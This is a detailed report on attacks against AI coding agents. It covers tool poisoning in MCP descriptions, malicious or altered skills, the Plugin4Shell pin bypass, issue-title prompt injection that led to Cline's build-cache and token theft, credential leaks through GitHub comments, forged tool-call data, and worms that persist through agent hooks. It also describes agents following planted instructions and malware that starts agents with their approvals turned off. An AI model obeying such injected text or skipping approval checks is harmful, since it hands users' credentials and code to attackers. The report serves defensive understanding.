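An attacker can swap an approved tool server for a malicious one if the approval applies only to the server's name, as a flaw in Cursor showed. When a project defined an MCP server, Cursor asked the user to approve it and remembered the answer under the server's name. In July 2025 the security company Check Point found that Cursor did not ask again if the command behind that name changed. An attacker who could edit a shared repository could add a harmless server, wait for colleagues to approve it, and then replace its command. The new command would run whenever a colleague opened the project.

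Cursor fixed this vulnerability (CVE-2025-54136) in version 1.3, which asks for approval again after any change to the server's definition. But the program behind an approved definition can still change, as with Codex's review of hooks.

A skill can also keep its real instructions outside the skill itself. In June 2026 the security company AIR tested this on real users with a harmless payload. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes the skill, which offered to build a web page with Google's Stitch design tool. To make the skill look trustworthy, AIR proposed adding it to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe.

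The skill told the agent to get further instructions from a web address, and AIR changed the content at that address after the skill had passed its checks. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the pull request and its review on GitHub and concludes that the usual scanners could not have caught the attack. As in Mozilla's test of Claude Code, the malicious text was not in the files the scanners examined.

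AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. *Plugin4Shell*, a later AIR report, describes this as having "seized control" of them, although the payload collected only the user's email address. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism about the number because AIR is its only source and was about to launch a managed skill marketplace. The test is better evidence that a skill can change after review than of how many people would install it.

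Attackers have used a similar delay against real users. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found a campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers copied genuine skills under similar names, left the copies harmless while downloads grew, then altered them to steal credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this figure counts downloads, not people, and it may include downloads from before the skills became malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but that users still have to delete their own copies.

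Some marketplaces do so little review that attackers can publish skills that are malicious from the start. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that 335 of them used a fake prerequisite to install a program that steals data from Macs. At the time, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

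A much larger audit, cited in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), tested 98,380 skills from community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.2%. The two audits covered different collections and used different methods, so the difference between their percentages doesn't show that malicious skills became more or less common. Neither percentage includes skills that turned malicious after the audit.

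Companies may not review skills much either. According to Yang and colleagues, skills usually come from a public marketplace, a repository that a developer copies, or a colleague who copies a file between projects. They find that a skill rarely goes through the checks that a company applies to its own libraries. According to *SkillGate* (2026), existing code scanners also tend to miss malicious skills because the harmful part is often plain text. *SkillGate* proposes classifying each skill before it reaches the agent. This could block a skill that is malicious from the start, but a later change to content that the skill links to would need another check.

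### Tool descriptions that instruct the model

An MCP server can mislead an agent before the agent uses any of its tools. At the start of a session, the server sends a list of its tools, with a description of each in ordinary language to help the model choose among them. In **tool poisoning**, a description also contains a malicious instruction.

The security company Invariant Labs named the attack and demonstrated it in a lab in April 2025. Its example was an addition tool whose description included an instruction to read a private login key from the user's machine and send its contents to the tool in an extra field. Cursor's agent followed the instruction. Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but the prompt did not show the full description or everything in the extra field, so the user could easily mistake the call for simple arithmetic.

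A poisoned tool can affect an agent's behavior even if the agent never calls it. The descriptions from all connected servers enter the model's context together, so text from one server can change how the model uses another. Invariant Labs showed this with a trusted server for sending email and a malicious server whose description led the agent to send the emails to the attacker's address.

In a later demonstration, Invariant Labs combined tool poisoning with a change after approval. A server first offered a harmless tool that returned a random fact. Once the user approved it, the server changed the tool's description, which led the agent to pass on the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. The fix for CVE-2025-54136 would not have stopped this because the settings file stayed the same.

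*MCPTox* (Wang et al., 2025) measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions, using 1,312 test cases built around 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 72.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks failed much more often than models refused them, so many failed for reasons other than caution. These models are old, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

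As one defence, the agent can save a hash of the descriptions the user approved and ask for approval again if they change. This would have caught the altered description in the WhatsApp demonstration, but not a server that keeps its descriptions and starts returning harmful text in its results. Users can pin a server's code to a fixed version only if the server runs on their own machine.

A remote server can also attack the agent's program without going through the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* reports a vulnerability that Pillar Security disclosed in October 2026. During sign-in, OpenCode on Windows passed a web address from the server to a command shell without quoting it properly, so the shell could run part of the address as a command. This needed no further consent from the user. The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32.

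Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, told the researchers that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". It still fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September. But it issued no CVE or security advisory, so tools that look for known vulnerabilities will not identify machines still running an old version. Anomaly's position depends on users connecting only to servers they trust, but a user who judged a server safe when adding it has no way to see that its operator has changed.

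### How Plugin4Shell got past the pin

Developers usually distribute plugins through Git repositories. Each saved version of a repository, called a commit, has a hash, which is a 40-character string that Git calculates from the commit's contents. Changing any character of the code would produce a different hash. A marketplace can therefore review one commit and record its hash, and every agent that installs the plugin can fetch that commit. Users should then keep getting the reviewed code even if the author later changes the repository.

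Plugin4Shell, which AIR published on 17 September 2026, broke this guarantee in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. It used branches, which are movable labels that developers attach to different lines of work, and did not involve forging a hash. Git allows almost any branch name, including one that looks exactly like a commit hash. When a name fits both a branch and a commit, Git silently uses the branch (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

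An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch with the pinned hash as its name, put different code on it, and make it the default branch. The agent would then request the reviewed commit but receive the attacker's code. It would still report a clean installation at the pinned commit because it never checked which commit it had received. Gemini CLI downloaded the right commit, but in its next step, a branch with a different misleading name could take that commit's place.

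To fix this, the agent checks which commit the files belong to after Git has put them in place, and stops if it differs from the pinned commit. Constantin describes this as a one-line fix.

An attacker could reach users without persuading them to install a new plugin, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and each update repeated the faulty step. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* quotes AIR as explaining that the malicious code reached existing users when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit. The attacker therefore needed the marketplace to accept an update, but that update could be harmless. A reviewer would examine the real commit and find nothing wrong, while users' agents would install the code on the branch.

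The attack also depended on where the plugin's repository was hosted. GitHub refuses branch names made of 40 hexadecimal characters, the form of a commit hash. Bitbucket allows them, as does any self-hosted Git server, including one run by an attacker. A marketplace could protect most users by accepting plugins only from GitHub, but according to AIR, this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support. It would also not protect Gemini CLI users, because that tool's weakness involved a different kind of name.

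| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix to the agent; GitHub blocks the misleading names on its own site |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Help Net Security and Constantin both report that Microsoft had not shipped a fix for Copilot. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* adds GitHub's response that its platform prevents anyone from creating branches or tags that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts. GitHub's rule protects Copilot users whose plugins all come from GitHub, but it doesn't fix Copilot itself, so a plugin from another host could still have exploited the flaw.

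Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security says lacks the pinning system the attack relies on. Moving removes this flaw, but whether it leaves users better protected against a changed plugin depends on what Antigravity does instead of pinning.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working attacks against all four agents, and told the vendors in June. Help Net Security reports these demonstrations but no attacks on real users. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (6 October 2026) lists the same two versions of Claude Code and Codex. Anyone with an older version should update, because no marketplace can make an agent check what it has installed. AIR nevertheless says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. The filter may add a check outside the agent, but AIR is also promoting its own products.

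### Takeovers of skills already in use

An attacker needs control of a plugin's repository to use Plugin4Shell. They can publish a new plugin and wait for people to adopt it, or take over a repository that people already trust, for example by stealing the owner's login, buying the project, or registering an account name that the owner has given up.

AIR calls the second approach SkillJacking. In its Plugin4Shell report, AIR says that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR doesn't say in its summary who took over the repositories. Help Net Security reports that AIR "demonstrated" this kind of takeover and "found" that the 925 skills had been hijacked, so the figures could count AIR's own tests, criminal attacks, or both.

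Neither account explains how AIR counted the agents. If it used a registry's install figures, one person with two machines would count twice, and a skill that was installed but never used would also count. A takeover also does no harm until the new owner changes something and the agent receives the change. The 134,000 is therefore AIR's estimate of how many agents the takeovers could reach, not the number of victims.

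AIR argues that the whole chain is proven because takeovers happen at scale and Plugin4Shell defeats the protection against them. But it demonstrated the two parts in separate research, and a real attack would need both to work on the same plugin. The repository would also have to be on a host that allows the misleading names, which rules out GitHub for three of the four agents.

A takeover could soon affect more kinds of agent at once. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for bundles of skills and MCP server settings. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes the format as vendor-neutral. Developers can write a plugin once for several products, so an attacker who takes over one plugin may not have to adapt it for each of them.

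### Would the agent notice a malicious skill?

If a skill turns malicious after review, the model could still refuse to follow it. Yang and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba. They chose these two agents because engineers at Transurban, a toll-road operator where some of the researchers work, had access to them.

The researchers took 471 attack commands from a public library of security tests. Six language models each wrote a short, harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required setup step. They put the file in a project and asked the agent to build a simple web application, with automatic approval on and a two-minute time limit.

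By their count, the attack succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and in 71.6% to 74.0% with Qwen Code. The lower figure in each pair comes from a majority vote of three small language models that read the transcripts. The higher figure adds runs that the vote had not counted, although the agent clearly stated that it would run the command. Success rates varied little with the model that wrote the description, except that Qwen Code was somewhat more resistant to descriptions written by DeepSeek-R1.

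However, an attack counted as successful even if the agent only said it would run the command. The researchers looked separately for evidence that a command had run, and found it in one of 5,629 runs. They blame the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which they say usually stopped the agent after it announced its intention. That may be right, but they also say that in early trials two minutes was enough for an agent to start or decline the command. The study shows that the agents readily accepted a malicious step, but not how often they would have carried it out.

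The agents' intentions were also hard to judge. For Qwen Code, the three judging models classified 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4% of runs as successful attacks, because its output often mentioned the setup step without indicating whether it would run it. One of the researchers therefore labelled 240 transcripts without seeing the models' classifications. Most were transcripts the models had classified differently. The researcher's labels gave estimates of 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 70.9% for Qwen Code, close to the models' majority vote. The averages are probably sound by the study's own definition, though they depend partly on one person's judgement.

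Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound on the risk, since they tried only one simple disguise. But the request they gave the agent also helped the attacker, because it told the agent to read every file, review the available skills, and carry out any necessary steps without asking questions. Fewer agents might have followed the skill if a developer had asked for a small bug fix.

In only 112 runs, about 2% of the total, the attack failed because the agent recognised a danger and refused. In most of the other failures, the agent either never mentioned the setup step or mentioned it and went on with the web application. These agents avoided the attack without noticing it, and a slightly different file might have worked on them.

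Qwen Code declined the step in another 74 runs because it had nothing to do with building a web application. Gemini CLI never declined for that reason. The agents differed most on commands meant to send data out of the machine, which succeeded in 38.5% of runs with Qwen Code and 95.5% with Gemini CLI. An agent that keeps to its task can avoid some attacks even when it doesn't recognise them. This protects less against a skill whose harmful step fits the task, such as one that steers the model's choice of package.

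The 96% can't be generalized to all coding agents, because the study did not include Claude Code or Codex and Google is retiring the agent with the worse result. Still, the tests suggest that a team should not count on its agent to notice when a skill it has used for months has changed.

### The backdoored Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, attackers reached users through a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, which adds Anthropic's agent to VS Code and similar editors. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, Cursor said in a security notice that the malicious version was in its own extension marketplace for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users were affected. Cursor also said that it had no evidence of a problem with Anthropic's official distribution, and that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version.

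Reports first disagreed about which marketplace had served the extension. Phorion, a Mac security company, said it had found the malicious version on Open VSX, a separate marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputes that the Open VSX version was compromised. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) names Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's account is the most reliable on this point, since the company runs the marketplace and had to take it offline.

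The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user did anything with it. It added the attacker's login key to the machine and opened a connection through which the attacker could log in. The connection stayed open after the user closed the editor, and the program was set to restart after a reboot. The code also sent the attacker machine details and the names of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold credentials. It did not send their values, but the attacker could have used the names to decide which machines to return to.

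At most 5,000 users were affected, and the attacker could probably have logged in to far fewer machines. The planted key worked only if the machine accepted remote logins. Turning on remote logins requires administrator rights, which the extension lacks on most Mac and Windows machines. On Macs, a mistake in the malware also often made it skip the attempt. Cursor also worked with a cloud provider to take the attacker's server offline, which cut the connection.

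Even a careful user had little chance of spotting the extension before installing it. It had the right name, was in the editor's usual marketplace, and appeared to contain the rest of the genuine program. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real", Sharma told Help Net Security. He added that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such software without a person involved. He recommends monitoring what an extension does, since a coding tool has no ordinary reason to add login keys to a machine.

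It is unclear how the attacker got the tampered version into the marketplace. Cursor audited access to the marketplace, found no other altered extensions, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service before reopening it. These steps are consistent with a suspected break-in at the marketplace itself, but they are also sensible precautions after any such incident.

Uninstalling the extension doesn't remove the backdoor, because the malware leaves separate scripts that keep running. Anyone who installed version 2.1.313 should look for an entry labelled "svc-telemetry" among the login keys their machine accepts. Cursor advises isolating an affected machine, considering a complete rebuild, and using a different, trusted machine to replace every credential the affected one could reach.

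## How can a stranger's message reach a published release?

Many software projects let a coding agent read incoming messages before any person does. If the agent can run commands, a stranger may be able to use a message to run commands on a machine that holds credentials or shares storage with the release system. In February 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent. The theft probably began with such a message, though nobody has published proof.

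### Why triage and review agents are exposed

Some projects run an agent in a CI workflow to sort and answer issues or review pull requests. On a public GitHub repository, anyone with an account can open an issue or propose a change, and doing so often starts the workflow automatically. The attacker therefore doesn't have to persuade a developer to copy a repository or install a package.

The agent works on a temporary machine called a runner, which usually holds a key for the language model and a token that lets the workflow act on the repository. The runner may also be able to write to storage that other workflows read. A hijacked agent can steal the key or token, or use the storage to reach a more privileged workflow.

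An agent that writes code can also add malicious code itself. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed that a stranger's issue could lead GitHub's Copilot agent to insert a backdoor once a maintainer had assigned the issue to it.

### From an issue title to a running command

Cline added its triage workflow on 21 December 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude Code and copied the issue's title into the prompt. Cline's settings let any GitHub user trigger the agent and let the agent run shell commands.

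The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month and described it in *Clinejection*, under the name adnanthekhan. He tested the first step on a copy of the repository, using his own API key. His issue title presented installing a package as a routine requirement, and the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, installed it in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The package had an install script, so its code ran before the model could inspect it.

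Khan worked out the remaining steps without attacking Cline's real repository. He relied on Cline's public workflow files and on a tool he had built for tampering with build caches and had already used to demonstrate similar flaws elsewhere. Cline later confirmed in its own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), that the steps were possible.

### How the build cache connected two workflows

A CI workflow normally starts on a fresh machine and has to download its dependencies each time. GitHub's cache saves time by letting one run store files for later runs. Workflows find each cache entry by a name called its key. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version, looked for its dependencies under a key that included a hash of the project's lockfile.

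The hash prevented the workflow from reusing outdated dependencies, but it did not protect against tampering because it was calculated from the lockfile, not the cached files. Anyone who could store an entry under the expected key could put anything in it. Security researchers call this attack build cache poisoning.

According to Khan, any workflow in a repository can read and write the cache, even if its own steps never use caching, and workflows on the default branch share the same entries. Willison (2026) instead says that Cline's triage and nightly workflows were connected because they used the same cache key for their dependencies. By Khan's account, the attacker didn't need the workflows to share a key, because code running in the triage workflow could choose any key.

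GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and Cline's triage workflow had no permission to delete one. But an attacker could make GitHub remove the real entries by filling the cache with junk, then store poisoned ones under the same keys. Since 20 November 2025, GitHub has removed entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, starting with the least recently used. Khan says the attack takes minutes and a single workflow run. Before that November change, GitHub removed entries only once every 24 hours, which made the attack much harder.

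At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow would restore the poisoned files, which could alter one of its later steps and run the attacker's code. This workflow had the credentials for publishing Cline on npm and two editor extension marketplaces, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX. The compromise of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, also used a build cache.

### Why limited permissions didn't contain the attack

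Cline had limited the triage workflow's token to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it couldn't change code. The only other secret the workflow could access directly was the key for Anthropic's models. Someone reviewing only this workflow might have concluded that a hijacked agent could do little more than post unwanted comments and run up a bill.

The restrictions protected the source code, and Rizwan reports that Cline found no unauthorised commits. But the restrictions applied to the workflow's token, and the attacker could store new files in the cache without extra permission. The nightly workflow then accepted those files without checking who had stored them.

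Cline had also protected its full releases better than its nightly ones. The full release workflow didn't use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. But the nightly credentials could publish full releases too. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tie a token to a publisher, so one token covers all of that publisher's extensions. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published nightly and full versions of its command-line tool under the same package name. Anyone who stole a nightly token could therefore skip Cline's approval step by publishing directly to the registry.

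Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access in a workflow that reads outsiders' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is slightly too strong, because a model may refuse some requests, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding what else the workflow can access. Cline has removed its triage agents and no longer uses the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials.

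### The unauthorised release of 17 February

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline several more times, but got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials.

Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and Open VSX. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

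At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose marketplace had contained hundreds of malicious skills. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m., and revoked the token. The VS Code and JetBrains versions of Cline were not affected.

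Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that poses no security risk. Cline found no malicious code in the package, but Cline's users still received a second agent they hadn't asked for, and the same install script could as easily have fetched malware.

The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity that the release was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Microsoft's threat analysts noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Fewer than 4,000 people probably ended up with OpenClaw, because the estimate includes repeat and automated downloads, and the install script would not have run for users who had turned such scripts off. The estimate therefore doesn't support the title of Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, which treats each download as a separate machine.

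### What is known about the token theft

Cline has confirmed that its triage workflow was vulnerable, that the flaw could have exposed its publishing credentials, and that someone used an exposed npm token for the release. It has not published logs or other evidence of how that person obtained the token. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), attributes the release to an unauthorised party with a compromised token.

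Other accounts vary in certainty. Khan writes that the culprit was "presumably" someone who had exploited the flaw he found, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". But Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw.

The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly runs failed in a way that legitimate runs rarely do, and the failures matched traces that Khan's tool can leave. He concludes that someone apparently poisoned the cache, though he can't tell whether they got in through the triage agent. The anonymous email also suggests that somebody had the credentials a week before the release.

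Snyk probably confuses stealing the token with using it when it places the exploit eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline removed the triage workflow and stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows on the day of the disclosure, so a theft by this route would have happened before Khan's post or very soon after it. Grith's report that Cline discovered its mistake with the token on 11 February contradicts the messages Khan published, which show Cline correcting itself only on 17 February.

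The outcome could have been much worse, because Cline had recently announced 5 million installs and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline audited every release since the triage workflow began, across its four distribution channels, and found no other unauthorised version.

### Stealing credentials through GitHub itself

In Cline's case, the attacker needed a second workflow to reach anything valuable. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, showed that an agent could also leak credentials from its own workflow. He named the attack "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's security review tool, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

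In each case, an outsider put instructions in an issue, a comment or the title of a pull request. The agent followed them, found a credential on the runner and revealed it on GitHub, for example in a review comment or a workflow log. The attacker needs no server to receive the data, according to Guan's post, reprinted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Blocking a runner's connections to unfamiliar addresses would therefore not prevent the theft, because the workflow needs to communicate with GitHub. The Copilot attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent first, but the other two needed no action from the victim.

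These were disclosed vulnerabilities, and SecurityWeek reports no attacks on real users. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and stopped its agent from using one tool. Google added more safety instructions to its agent's prompt. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design.

Guan objects that these responses leave the agents with broad access to tools in the same place as the secrets. He believes the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different text, but he didn't attempt a full attack after the fix. His criticism of Google's change is more convincing, because an agent with the same tools and a longer prompt still depends on the model to recognise every attack.

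### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented tests of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, each in its own developers' repository. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that this choice of repositories prevented the vendors from blaming users for bad settings.

Claude Code's workflow passed commands through 23 security checks, but Meged found a way to run code despite them. After Anthropic fixed this, he found another way to extract secrets, and after the next fix he found a third, which sent information out through another website's public download counts. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), this last attack left no logs and made no connection to the attacker's own server. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性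 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) notes that the flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-54316 is not easy to exploit, because the attacker must also misuse an outside service.

Meged argues that Anthropic's fixes, which he doesn't consider careless, each solved a specific problem but left the same weakness between components. A check approves a command because it looks harmless, and the workflow publishes the output by default. As he told Help Net Security, "Neither decision is wrong alone. Together, they're an exfiltration chain." Anthropic paid him for each finding, but he worries that paying for individual bugs encourages a company to treat them as unrelated.

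The Gemini CLI attack came closest to compromising a release. Meged used the settings that Google recommends for workflows that read untrusted text. Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but those commands could still read them from the program that started them. Mynavi News reports that an attacker could have used a stolen GitHub token to compromise the main Gemini CLI repository, and through it the organisations that use the tool. Meged is not reported to have altered Google's code or published anything.

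Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present. The AGENTS.md attack that Meged found in Codex led OpenAI to separate its workflow stages. The vendors fixed the reported flaws before Novee published the details. Underhill warns that organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed, because they may have copied the same defaults.

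### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Ten days after the unauthorised Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking real projects through pull requests. It targeted six repositories over 37 hours on 27 and 28 February. Cohen (2026) analyses the campaign in *Hackerbot-Claw*, written for Pillar Security.

Five of the six projects were attacked through ordinary mistakes in their CI workflows, with no language model on the victim's side. The workflows had elevated permissions when they ran a stranger's code or unsafely used text such as a file name. Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used vulnerability scanner, suffered the most serious damage. One of its workflows held a token for the whole organisation, which the attacker used to deface the project, delete 97 releases and obtain credentials for the extension marketplaces.

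The attacker then published a malicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension on Open VSX, less than 45 minutes after the first steps against the project. This route from a stranger's contribution to a published release is better documented than the one in the Cline case. When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents with their approval checks turned off and prompt them to collect and send out credentials. A later version was meant to upload the results to a new repository in the victim's GitHub account. Cohen found no such public repositories, so it's unknown whether the extension stole anything.

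The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent. Cohen's summary calls autonomous operation highly likely, but his fuller assessment is that a person directed the campaign and used a language model to carry it out. The account submitted its first change 11 seconds after copying a repository, which suggests automation. But someone had started the account's own workflows by hand ten times, and its choice of targets showed judgement.

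The remaining target, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the contents of the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, with instructions to deface the README, make unauthorised changes and post a false approval. Claude Code recognised the attack within 82 seconds, refused to follow the instructions and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried a milder version that presented the instructions as a consistency policy, and Claude Code detected that too.

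Cohen describes this as the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack at the moment of execution. It shows that a model can protect a project when a workflow lets strangers rewrite the model's instructions, but two attempts on one repository are weak evidence of how often it will. An attack that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row about a quarter of the time. The instructions were also unusually easy to recognise as hostile, since a reviewer has no reason to vandalise the project it is reviewing. When Khan used an issue title to request a routine installation, Claude Code complied every time.

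### Forged evidence that a review took place

Claude Code could refuse hackerbot-claw because the planted text contained recognisable instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that supply false information instead. The agent continues with its user's task but bases its decisions on facts the attacker invented.

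A developer might ask an agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code is safe. The agent first reads the description, which the contributor wrote. In the researchers' attack, the description contains text that imitates the record of a tool call, including a harmless-looking set of code changes. The agent mistakes this for code it has already fetched. It reviews the forged changes, finds nothing wrong and merges the real ones without reading them.

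The researchers demonstrated this against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In a related attack, a stranger's comment on an issue appeared to come from a maintainer, which led the agents to run a command on the developer's machine. By default, all three agents asked for approval before the harmful step, but the explanation they showed the user was based on the same forged information, so the step looked justified. A developer could catch the bad merge by reading the code outside the agent, but the agent was supposed to save them that work.

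In broader tests of six models, forged data succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when it was in JSON, a common format for tool results. A model may interpret forged markers as real boundaries even when they are inexact and ordinary software would treat them as plain text. Against the strongest of the tested defences designed for agents, conventional planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. These figures come from benchmarks, so they don't measure how often an agent would merge a malicious pull request.

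Many existing defences look for planted instructions or check whether the agent has strayed from its user's request. Choi and colleagues explain that neither works well here, because the text may contain no instruction and the agent still appears to be doing its job. Random labels that an attacker can't predict helped with some data formats. Removing suspicious characters also worked, but made the agents much less useful. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

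For pull requests, ordinary software could block a merge unless its own records show that the agent fetched the current code. This would not guarantee a good review, but it would prevent a merge when the agent has seen only a stranger's description of the code.

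## How have worms spread through coding agents' settings?

A worm is malware that spreads without an attacker directing each step. In 2026 a series of worms spread through npm packages and their publishers' accounts. Most of these worms also wrote to coding agents' settings, which let them run again after a developer deleted the infected package and reach colleagues who had never installed it. These were real attacks, but nobody has a reliable count of the victims.

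### How a package worm spreads

The pattern goes back to Shai-Hulud, a worm that hit npm in September 2025. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, called it "a supply chain attack that conducts a supply chain attack" in Krebs on Security's *Self-Replicating Worm Hits 180+ Software* (2025). Microsoft's analysis of ChainDrop, a related worm from August 2026, describes the cycle in detail.

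Suppose the maintainer of the date library installs an infected package. An install script starts the malware before the installation finishes and anyone can test the result. The malware collects credentials from files, environment variables and command-line tools, then tries them on npm, GitHub and cloud services to find out what they give access to. If one is an npm publishing token, the malware lists every package the maintainer can publish. It downloads the latest release of each, adds a copy of itself and an install script, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result. Anyone who installs the new version of the date library is then infected in the same way.

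According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, ChainDrop needed a stolen token that could publish without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Projects often create such tokens so that CI workflows can publish without a person present.

Many of the malicious releases had no matching change in the project's source code, because the malware altered the published package directly. A reviewer who read only the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

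### What agent settings add

Uninstalling an infected package normally stops its code from running again, although the attacker still has the stolen credentials. Mini Shai-Hulud, a version of the worm that appeared in April 2026, can run even after the package is uninstalled because it adds a session-start hook to Claude Code and an editor task to VS Code. The hook and its copy of the malware are stored outside the package. If the developer has since replaced the stolen credentials, the next Claude Code session can expose the new ones too.

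Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that when a developer starts Claude Code in an infected repository, a hook downloads a JavaScript runtime, which then runs credential-stealing malware. The malware reads more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations, and nothing appears in the terminal.

The same files can also infect other people. The malware uses a stolen GitHub credential to commit them to the victim's repositories, and colleagues receive them when they next download the code. According to Elastic Security Labs, ChainDrop could add the files to as many as 50 branches of each repository if it found a token belonging to a GitHub App, an automated tool with its own access. A team that cleaned only its main branch could then reinfect itself by switching to another branch.

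Elastic warns that a developer can be infected just by opening such a repository, and *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) gives businesses a similar warning. The warning applies better to colleagues who already trust the folder, since a newcomer would normally see a trust dialog first. Those colleagues are also the most likely to download the infected commit.

### Was Mini Shai-Hulud the first?

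Sonar calls Mini Shai-Hulud the first real-world supply chain attack designed to persist through coding agents. Snyk similarly dates the first such persistence to 29 April 2026. But another worm had changed agents' settings two months earlier.

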